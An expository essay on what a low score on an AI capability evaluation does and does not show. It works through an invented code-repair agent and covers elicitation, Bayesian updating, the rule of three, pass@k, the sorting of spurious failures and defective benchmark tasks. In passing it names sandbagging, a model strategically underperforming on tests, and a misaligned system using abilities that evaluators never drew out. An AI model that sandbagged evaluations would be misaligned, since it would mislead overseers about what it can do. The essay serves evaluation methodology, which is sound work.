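# When a low score on a capability evaluation is evidence of limited capability in deployment

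## What a capability test measures and what people infer from a low score

A capability evaluation is a test meant to find out what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. It usually consists of a set of tasks, a rule for marking each answer, and a score, often the share of tasks the system got right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that different readers want different things from the score. Developers and regulators use it to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use it to judge whether the system can take over some of their work.

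The following example is invented and will be used throughout. A company tests a software agent on 50 tasks. In each task, the agent has to find and repair a fault in a large codebase (the full source text of a program, spread over thousands of files). It gets one attempt per task and may read and write up to 2 million tokens, the word-pieces in which language models process text. It solves 0 of 50. Someone on the security team concludes that the agent cannot do harm, because a system this bad at finding faults will not find the ones that attackers exploit. Someone in engineering concludes that the agent is not worth using. Either may be right, but neither conclusion follows from the score alone, and the two require quite different additional premises.

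### The thing under test

The agent is a language model and a harness (also called a scaffold) working together over many steps. The model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every candidate for the next one. It cannot open a file without the harness, which is the software that turns the scores into text, supplies tools such as a command line, keeps a memory and sets the rules for submitting an answer. The agent's limit of 2 million tokens is called its token budget.

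In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define the model as the central function alone and treat everything else, even the procedure for cutting text into tokens, as background conditions of the test. They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. They also allow that a sufficiently complex harness may amount to a new model. Under this definition, inferring that the model can't do the task means generalizing from the 50 failures in one harness to every harness anyone might build.

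### Success if it tried

Harding and Sharadin's account of capability is, roughly, that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They develop it by asking whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck, so he must be reliable over many vases. Bad lighting might make him fail even if he has the skill. He might also score perfectly because he has seen these vases before and remembers the labels, which is a different skill.

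Under the full definition, a model is able to do X if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the relevant tasks whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at X. "Trying" to do X means only that the output aims at X in this sense, and implies no will or effort. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural check for it. The output should change when a part of the input that matters to X changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant parts change. For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "plus" replaces the sign. For the repair agent, one could move the fault to another file and see whether the agent's edits follow it.

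An output can pass this check and still be wrong, so the account separates failed attempts from non-attempts, which makes it useful for interpreting low scores. The evaluation protocol that Harding and Sharadin propose discards the non-attempts and looks for success among the remaining runs. Suppose the logs show that the agent submitted a summary of the code in 30 of the 50 runs, and looked for the fault and missed it in the other 20. The company then has only 20 failures to reason from. This is weaker evidence than it thought it had, because reliability is harder to estimate from fewer attempts.

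The words "some set of background conditions" matter most when the score is low, because one favourable setting is enough to establish an ability, while inability requires that no setting would have worked. A score of 0 out of 50 in a single setting rules out, at best, that setting. Nobody can try every setting, so a claim of inability always depends on a further claim that the people running the test searched well. Elicitation is this search, using better prompts, better tools, more compute, or fine-tuning (further training on the task). The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the test drew out and what better elicitation would draw out. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a different model, but Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a very small amount of it brings success, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

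### Performance and propensity

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies this distinction to language models, defining performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers almost always use the distinction to ask whether a machine's success was a trick, while taking its failures at face value. They call the assumption that failing a task always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight".

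A dispute over analogical reasoning shows how hard it can be to settle what a low score means. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet, saw performance fall, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Supplying the tool can show whether counting caused the failures, but not whether a system that needs the tool "really" has the skill, because that depends on how the skill is defined. This second question hardly matters for predicting what will happen in deployment, provided the deployed system has the tool.

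The opposite mistake is to assume that every failure hides competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the error of attributing human-like traits too readily with that of dismissing capacities that take an unfamiliar form.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when nobody is testing its limits. Developers commonly train models on human preference ratings, which makes the models far less likely to attempt harmful tasks. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, a model trained this way would still succeed if it tried. A score of zero made up of refusals therefore reflects the model's propensity. The distinction is less clear if training works so well that no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem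 and point to an amended analysis that could address it.

### Four steps from test to conclusion

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also admits to having no precise way of separating skills from propensities. It instead uses a practical definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some risk metric in a particular deployment. By that standard, the company has not finished its evaluation. Its score of 0 of 50 records what the agent did on one occasion, so it is a lower bound, and the security team needs an upper bound. The essay describes four steps for getting one.

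The security team should specify a risk metric in writing. The essay's example is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into company code per month. The team might choose the number of exploitable faults the agent finds per month in software its users don't own. Without a written metric, "harm" can come to include things like fraudulent emails, which the 50 tasks give no evidence about.

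A proxy task stands in for the task one cares about. Redwood Research wants it to resemble the dangerous task or contain easier components of it, because a system that fails an easy component will probably fail the whole task. The company's proxy doesn't meet this criterion because it requires finding and repairing a fault, whereas an attacker needs to find and exploit one. An agent that found the fault in 35 of the 50 codebases but failed every repair would score zero and could still be quite useful to an attacker.

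The next step is elicitation, which means pushing performance on the proxy as high as it will go. Redwood Research splits this into two jobs. The first is to check that the testers, who stand in for people who might adapt the system for harmful purposes, are at least as capable as those people. The second is to allow for the model doing better in deployment than in the test. This could happen because the model sandbagged (strategically underperformed), because it had an aversion to dangerous tasks, which can emerge even in a model trained only to be helpful, or because it imitated human methods that suit it badly. The last of these could matter even in ordinary evaluations. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a harness that forced them to work at a human pace might well have lowered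 their scores. The company in the example made one attempt in one harness and did almost no elicitation.

The last step, extrapolation, is to infer deployment capability from the proxy result. Deployment capability is what the system can achieve in real use with the tools, time, help and number of attempts available there. The inference can fail simply because deployment involves more attempts than the test. An agent that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts will usually score 0 of 50, but it would succeed about 50 times a month if it made 10,000 attempts. Redwood Research also restricts its argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed.

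The engineering team reaches its conclusion through a similar chain, with a measure of usefulness in place of the risk metric, but the third step has to establish much less. It only has to give an estimate for the conditions the company would actually use, not a ceiling over all possible conditions. This estimate is of what Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific ability. To measure it, evaluators fix whatever the users cannot change, vary only what they can, and test on tasks like those that will come up. If the company intends to run this agent in this harness, with one attempt and 2 million tokens, on faults like these 50, then a score of 0 of 50 is good evidence that the company will be disappointed.

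The main weakness in inferring limited capability from a low score is that people may help the model in deployment. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do X" from "a person can do X using the model", and the second can be true when the first is false. An agent that never completes a repair but often opens the right file might still save an engineer or an attacker an hour.

### Why a score is already an inference

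So far the score itself has passed as a plain fact. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that it isn't one: to treat a score as evidence of capability is to presuppose a theory of what capability is, and most evaluators leave the theory unstated. The usual one comes from classical test theory, which writes each observed result as

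$$\phi_i = \theta_i + \epsilon_i,$$

a true score on task $i$ plus a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. Capability is then the average over tasks. Under this theory 0 of 50 means that the agent's average ability on such tasks is close to nil.

Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school examinations, models an agent's chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a_i\theta - b_i)$, where $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, $a_i$ is a weight, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If all 50 tasks are hard, a zero shows only that $\theta$ is below the level at which successes would start to appear, and an agent just below that level gets the same score as one far below it. A third family, cognitive diagnostic models, treats capability as a list of separate skills. In the strict version, a task requires all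 of its skills, so an agent that lacks only one (running the program's tests, say) fails every task that needs it, apart from lucky guesses. Its score could rise sharply if it gained that skill.

The company can take steps to tell these readings apart. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and looks for stable patterns across groups of similar tasks. The company could start by sorting the 50 logs by codebase size and by the point at which each run went wrong. Adding some easier tasks would help more.

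Jo and Wilson have a further objection, which applies to all of these theories. Their assumptions were built for people, whose slips are roughly random, while the errors of AI systems shift systematically with wording, settings and context. They add terms for this:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i,$$

with $x_i$ for the features of the question, such as its phrasing, $h$ for settings such as the randomness of sampling, and $c$ for context such as standing instructions. In the running example $h$ and much of $c$ were the same in all 50 runs. If the harness was hurting the agent, it could hurt it 50 times, and another 500 tasks in the same harness would not average the damage away.

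Jo and Wilson analysed the results of seven open models on eight tasks under four theories to show that the choice of theory matters in practice. Averaging and item response theory produced mostly the same rankings. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and received a lower ability estimate on the easier one, and estimates of "social reasoning" rose markedly once the analysis accounted for the possibility that missing world knowledge might have caused some failures. The tasks used short questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much results would differ between theories for agents working on a codebase.

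One reasonable objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a crude average has done its job if it helps a team improve its product. Jo and Wilson consider this objection and accept that such use is legitimate. They worry about people later using the same number in an argument it was never designed for, which is roughly what happens when the security team uses the engineering team's score of 0 out of 50.

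### A claim that someone could test

"The agent can't fix bugs in large codebases" names no version, no conditions and no rate of success. Carro and colleagues list what a capability claim should pin down, including the system's name and version, its settings, tools and token limits, the task, the criterion for a good answer and the metric that measures it. Their framework also has a place for baselines, the reference points that evaluators typically use when they compare systems or approaches, and a human baseline would be useful here. If experienced engineers under the same limits repaired only 3 of the 50 faults, the agent's zero would look rather different. Since tools and harnesses change, the claim needs a period as well. Engineering's version might then read:

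> Between October 2026 and March 2027, the current version of the model will repair fewer than one in ten of the faults reported in the company's own large codebases. It will run in the company's present harness, with one attempt and 2 million tokens per task and no human help. A repair counts if the program then passes tests the agent has not seen.

The 50 runs are direct evidence about this claim if the test faults resemble the reported ones, and anyone with access to the agent can disprove the claim if it is false. The security team needs a broader claim, that over the same six months no customer will find more than some stated number of exploitable faults with the model's help, even using any harness available to them and as many attempts as they can pay for. The company's test used one harness and a fixed number of attempts, involved no skilled user, and gave no credit for finding a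 fault without repairing it.

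## How much a failure should change one's belief

The company's 50 failed runs give the security team some evidence that the agent can't repair such a fault, even though no number of failures could prove it. A single successful repair would have proved that the agent can. On one view of testing, this difference is a reason to ignore the runs altogether, but it shows only that the failures aren't proof.

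### The case for counting only successes

Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, asked how anyone could know that a computer's multiplication circuit works. The one at his university multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers, so there were $2^{54}$ possible multiplications. Trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can try only a negligible fraction, and they may miss whole classes of awkward cases. Users still need every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to compute. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

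Testing a model for a dangerous capability is like testing a program for a bug, but with far more inputs to search. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more possible four-token prompts than Dijkstra's circuit had multiplications. Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and write programs whose structure lets the programmer prove them correct. Developers of language models can't do this, because training sets the model's billions of internal numbers and nobody knows how to derive from them a proof of what the model can't do.

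People who experimented with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, found the same asymmetry. Sampling a model's outputs can prove that it knows something, but not that it doesn't, because the answers depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-3 at first scored below chance on a benchmark about the meaning of words in context, but scored above 70% with better prompts. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 through a text-adventure game built on the model, looking for questions it would fail. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly. Failure on a hard test has more possible explanations than success does. A child hardly ever does well on an intelligence test by accident, but may do badly because she dislikes the examiner.

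Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced AI, apply this reasoning to safety decisions in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can give lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a system's best performance. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. They add that a model with only some of the skills needed for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt, so even failures on tests of those component skills are not entirely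 reassuring.

### What one failure is worth

Barnett and Thiergart accept one kind of prediction from scores. If a system correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standardised set, they write, evaluators can expect a similar result on other questions from that set. The same should hold at 0%. A system that fails a large sample of the questions will probably fail most of the others, at least under the same conditions, so the low score already puts a modest upper bound on its performance.

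Geologists faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to the geologist Dugald Bell. A colleague quoted Bell in 1895, in a dispute over whether a glacier had carried certain boulders to England, after a critic of the glacier theory asked where the glacier's ridge of debris was. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence when he denied that the sea had once covered the land. The sea would have left traces in innumerable places, he argued, and geologists had found hardly any. His two positions are compatible if what matters is how likely the evidence was to be found. Brewer calls this the Probabilistic View, on which absence of evidence is evidence of absence when one would strongly expect to find the evidence.

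Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $C$ mean that the agent has the capability and $F$ that it fails the test, and let $d$ be the probability that the test would reveal the capability if the agent had it. Assume for simplicity that an agent without the capability always fails. Then

$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{P(C)\,(1-d)}{P(C)\,(1-d) + (1 - P(C))}.$$

Suppose the security team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability. If the test reveals the capability 90% of the time when it is present, a failure should lower that estimate to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If the test reveals it only 30% of the time, a failure should lower the estimate to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. The table gives the results for other starting estimates.

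| Chance that the test reveals the capability | Belief after a failure, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

In every cell, a failure lowers the belief but never takes it to zero. In the top row the change is so small that calling the failure worthless does little harm, which is probably why people still repeat the slogan. A failure would prove the capability absent only if the test were certain to reveal it ($d = 1$). Such tests exist for narrow questions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a programmer can prove a function correct by trying every input if the number of inputs is finite (and, as Dijkstra's circuit shows, small).

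Dijkstra was right that testing a black box by sampling can't prove absence, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure alone is not strong evidence when nothing is known about $d$. But evidence of absence can be weaker or stronger, and Barnett and Thiergart rely on this when they discuss misuse. They allow that evaluators could in principle assess what malicious people might do with a current model, provided the evaluators are better than those people at eliciting its capabilities. In that case, $d$ is high for any capability an attacker could find. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a misaligned system acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit.

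For a new AI system, an estimate such as 90% for the chance that a capable agent would score above zero is partly a judgement. The company can improve on a guess by running several systems that it knows can repair such faults through the same 50 tasks in the same harness. If nine out of ten score above zero, 90% is a reasonable starting figure. This assumes that the new agent, if capable, would show its ability as readily as they did, and an agent that works in an unfamiliar way might not.

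"Failed" also leaves out much of what happened in a run. The company should apply Bayes' rule to everything it observed, because the details can reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose the agent opened the right file and wrote a repair with one wrong line. The run scores zero, but an agent that sometimes succeeds is much more likely to produce such a run than one that never does. After reading a few such logs, the company should probably raise its estimate.

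Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View is incomplete. Some geologists date the start of plate tectonics by arguing from the absence of certain very old rocks, although nobody can confidently expect such rocks to have survived. Brewer defends this practice because it gives researchers a reason to examine the assumptions behind the inference, such as what erosion destroys. The company could use its score of zero in the same way, by provisionally assuming that the agent can't repair these faults and asking anyone who disagrees to explain what stopped it. This is a good way to organise an investigation, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to be capable, so the security team can't treat the assumption as a finding.

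### Zero successes and the rule of three

So far capability has been all or nothing. Most agents succeed some of the time, and the useful quantity is then the success rate $p$. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

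The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the success rate after zero successes in 50 independent attempts (the exact figure is 5.8%).

The rule of three comes from medicine, where the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983 for studies in which no patient had suffered some feared harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster themselves. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review medical studies, reviewers should ask how many patients a study followed, for how long, and how thorough its methods of detecting harm were. The formula can't answer the last question. Likewise, it accounts for the company's 50 attempts but not for whether each attempt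 gave the agent a fair chance.

The bound also allows success rates high enough to matter. An agent that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, chance of failing all 50. Over 200 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. At 2 million tokens per attempt, 3,000 attempts would use as many as 6 billion tokens.

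The 95% in the rule describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would produce no successes. To say how probable it is that the rate lies below 6%, the company needs a prior, which states how likely it thought different rates were before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a prior that uses whatever information is available, because priors designed to express ignorance can give conflicting results. After 0 of 50, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.0%. If earlier agents of the same family repaired about one fault in ten, and the company gives this record the weight of 2 repairs in 20 tasks, its estimate after the test is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

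The 6% bound is pessimistic, which a security team may prefer, but that pessimism can cause problems when someone uses the bound in a later calculation. The paper on priors concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, and that comparisons become incoherent when they mix methods. For example, if a second agent repaired 2 of the 50 faults, its observed rate would be 4%. A report that compared this rate with the first agent's upper bound of 6% would rank the agent with no repairs above the one with two.

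### Fifty failures with one cause

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent, but the company's 50 runs may well not be, because they all used the same harness. Suppose a capable agent would repair 10% of such faults in a working harness and an incapable one would repair none. If the runs are independent, a capable agent has a 0.5% chance of scoring zero ($0.9^{50}$), so a zero lowers a 50% belief that the agent is capable to about 0.5%.

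Now add a 20% chance that something in the harness makes every run fail, such as a command that doesn't save the agent's edits. The probability that a capable agent scores zero becomes

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.204,$$

and the belief falls only to 17%. With 500 tasks instead of 50 it would still be 17%, which puts a number on Jo and Wilson's point about errors common to every run. The zero also makes a broken harness more likely, raising its probability from 20% to 33%. If engineers then examined the harness and established that it worked, the belief in a capable agent would drop to about 0.5%. An afternoon spent on that check would be worth far more than another 450 runs.

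Repeated failures at the same task can also share a cause. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) took 618 tasks in which agents operate simulated apps and added up to four hazards to each one's environment, without changing the task or the correct result. One hazard was a message from an acquaintance that contradicted the user's instructions, and another was an error that left it unclear whether a change had gone through. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all the hazards.

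If every attempt had a fresh 31% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time. The actual gain from repetition was smaller. Twelve of the 13 models that made four attempts did worse in their best of four with the hazards than in a single attempt without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 44% of the tasks in its best of four with the hazards and 93% in a single attempt without them. Presumably the message that misled an agent once often misled it again. Lia and Dipta could trace these failures to the hazards because they kept each task fixed and changed only its surroundings, and the company could do the same with its harness.

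### Reach and reliability

An agent's reach is the set of tasks it solves at least occasionally given many attempts. Its reliability on a task is how often a single attempt succeeds. A test with one attempt per task measures average reliability and gives little information about reach. The 6% bound applies to the average success rate over tasks like the 50 tested. The company has seen only one failure on each of those tasks, and the same formula with $n = 1$ allows a success rate as high as 95% on any one of them.

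A low average score can hide tasks that an agent solves sometimes. Suppose an agent can't do 40 of 50 tasks at all and succeeds at each of the other 10 on 5% of attempts. Its average success rate is 1%, and with one attempt per task, it will score zero in about 60% of tests. With 100 independent attempts per task, it will solve nearly all of those 10 at least once, raising the share of tasks solved to about 20%.

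Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, write its expected value as

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$. An agent that solves every one of 50 tasks 2% of the time has the same average as an agent that always solves one task and never any of the others. With 200 attempts per task, the expected share solved is 98% for the first agent and still 2% for the second.

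Wang and colleagues propose cut-offs for sorting tasks by $p_i$. They count a task as beyond the model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the rule-of-three bound after 128 failures in a row. They count it as feasible if the rate is at least 12.5%, which gives an average of one success in eight attempts. These cut-offs are convenient but easy to overinterpret. At a rate of 12.5%, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time, which few people would call reliable. Wang and colleagues also describe success below the lower cut-off as effectively a zero-probability event, which is too strong, as their own example shows. In it, a model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time, so its success rate on the whole problem is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. The model will fail 128 attempts in a row 73% of the time, but it has a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

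The same arithmetic makes zeros on long tasks hard to interpret. If the model's success rate on each step rises from 30% to 70%, its success rate on a five-step problem rises to 17%. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success rates on whole problems tracked the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Dijkstra had used the same multiplication to argue that a large program needs extremely reliable parts.

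The repair agent also has to get five steps right: finding the file, understanding the fault, writing the repair, running the program's tests and submitting the result. If it succeeds at each step 30% of the time, it has an 89% chance of scoring 0 of 50. At 70% per step, it would repair about 8 of the 50. These figures are rough because they assume that the steps are independent and that the agent never goes back to correct a mistake. Still, an agent that is moderately competent at every step can easily look incapable of the whole task, which is one more reason to sort the logs by the point of failure.

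To learn about reach, the company should pick some of its tasks and attempt each many times. The security team needs this information most where an attacker can retry easily and recognise success, for instance by running each attempted exploit on a private copy of the program. At a success rate of 2%, the attacker would need 50 attempts on average, or at most 100 million tokens under the company's limit. That success rate would be much less useful to the attacker if every failed attempt risked setting off an alarm. For the engineering team, a rate of 2% means one good repair in about 50 proposals. That may be tolerable if automated tests can reject the other 49, but probably not if engineers have to read them all.

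## Finding failures caused by the test itself

The previous section's 20% chance of a broken harness was a guess. The company should improve on it by checking the tasks and its logs of all 50 runs for spurious failures, which have a cause other than lack of the tested skill, such as a broken tool or a grader that marks correct answers wrong. The search needs rules, because anyone who wants a higher score can find something in the test to blame for almost any failure.

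### Sorting the failures

METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, set out such rules in March 2024. Evaluators divide the tasks into a development set, which they may experiment on freely, and a test set, which determines the score. They give the agent decent tools, run it on the development set, read the transcripts of its failures and sort the failures into three kinds.

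| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | What to do if it appears in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | One easy fix would work on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, correct the faulty step and let the run continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Nobody knows an easy fix | The agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set |
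| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix what one reasonably can on the development set and leave the rest |

Because one fix should work nearly everywhere, some failures that look like plain bugs don't count as spurious. If the agent's browser can't display one particular website, an engineer could add a special rule for that site, but this would tailor the harness to the test, so METR treats this failure as a tradeoff. Under the guidelines, a bad habit, such as waiting for a human's approval that will never come, is spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the task could spot and correct it, and if the mistakes are consistently in the same direction. For example, always assuming tasks are easier than they are is a spurious problem, while sometimes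 overestimating and sometimes underestimating token use is a real one.

Evaluators repeat this process until no spurious failures remain on the development set and they have dealt with the other major types of failure, or at least the five biggest. Then they run the test set. They write an explanation for every run that still counts as failed, so that an outsider can read the transcripts and check how the failures were sorted.

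METR also lists warning signs that evaluators can spot from scores alone. An agent should succeed often on the easiest tasks and less often as tasks get harder, so a low score on easy tasks suggests a problem with the setup. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task (such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10) suggest an ambiguous task or a tool that sometimes crashes. If the company's 50 tasks include a few that a junior engineer could finish in ten minutes, and the agent fails those, the company should suspect a flaw in its test more than a lack of capability in the agent.

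The procedure tends to be generous because METR designed it for judging danger, where missing an ability is the more serious mistake. Counting a run as a success because its failure looked fixable suits the security team's purpose, but it would mislead the engineering team, which wants to know what the agent will do as it stands. Sorting failures also depends on judgement. METR's *Resources*, its collection of evaluation materials, warns that evaluators may excuse a real failure, or miss an easily fixable weakness because it never shows up as a distinct mistake. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them to run a full evaluation, and it called its recommendations reasoned guesses.

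### Fixable failures in GPT-4o and o1

Later in 2024, METR applied this sorting to OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks that ranged from looking up a date to training a machine-learning model. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. They classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 as tradeoffs. In one run, the agent had to find the word behind a scrambled code. It wrote one program, which found nothing, and then submitted "fence".

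METR then tested whether failures of this sort were as easy to fix as they looked. It rewound 10 failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, returning each to the point just before the mistake. It sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, then let the run continue. Four of the 10 runs succeeded. Of the other six, three ended with the agent repeating nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens.

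An agent that gets past one mistake may then make another. Suppose an agent scores 50 out of 100 and half of its failures are spurious. Counting all 25 as successes would raise its score to 75, but if only four in ten of them would have succeeded, the better estimate is 60. The four-in-ten figure is itself rough, because it comes from only ten runs, METR had picked a kind of mistake that was easy to correct, and some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction.

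The same kind of reading led METR to withhold a conclusion about OpenAI's o1 models. According to the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR had about two weeks with two early members of the family, o1-preview and o1-mini. In a simple harness, the models struggled with their tools, and o1-preview scored below the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After slight changes to the harness, including choosing among several proposed actions at each step, o1-preview did about as well as Claude. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures looked like fundamental limits. In its own summary, METR wrote that the models had not exceeded the best public model but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

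OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) covers METR's test of a checkpoint of o1. With a tailored harness, the model performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still judged around 70% of the failures likely to be spurious, and many of them involved incorrect use of the tools. It had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it could not easily fix this. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that much of that 70% would probably still have failed after a first repair. But METR had no way of knowing how much, so it declined to treat the score as an upper limit on the model's capability. These models are long out of date, and the episode is now useful mainly as an example of an evaluator reporting a modest score without taking it as reassurance.

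### Defective tasks in widely used benchmarks

The faults described so far have mostly been in the agent or its harness, but the tasks can also be faulty. Recent audits have found faulty tasks to be much more common than most benchmark users assumed.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks similar to the company's. Each comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project and the project later fixed. The model gets the report and the old code, and must write a fix that passes tests it isn't shown. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that models were reaching their limits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in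 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

A review of 138 coding tasks found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair failed unless it happened to use that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and failed on the other two.

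The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more. Defective tasks make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures because it fails fewer of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, they account for 10 of the 55 failures (18%) of a model that solves 45 tasks, and 10 of the 20 failures (50%) of a model that solves 80. The company's agent failed all 50 tasks, so its failures don't help identify the defective ones. The company would do better to run a stronger agent on the same tasks and first check those that both agents fail.

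Reading the tasks in advance does not replace investigating why models fail them. SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 clean-up in which three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and OpenAI kept 500. Some flaws still got through, and people found them by investigating why capable models kept failing the same tasks after many attempts.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were broken. In a separate check, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.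 *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* mentions another audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken".

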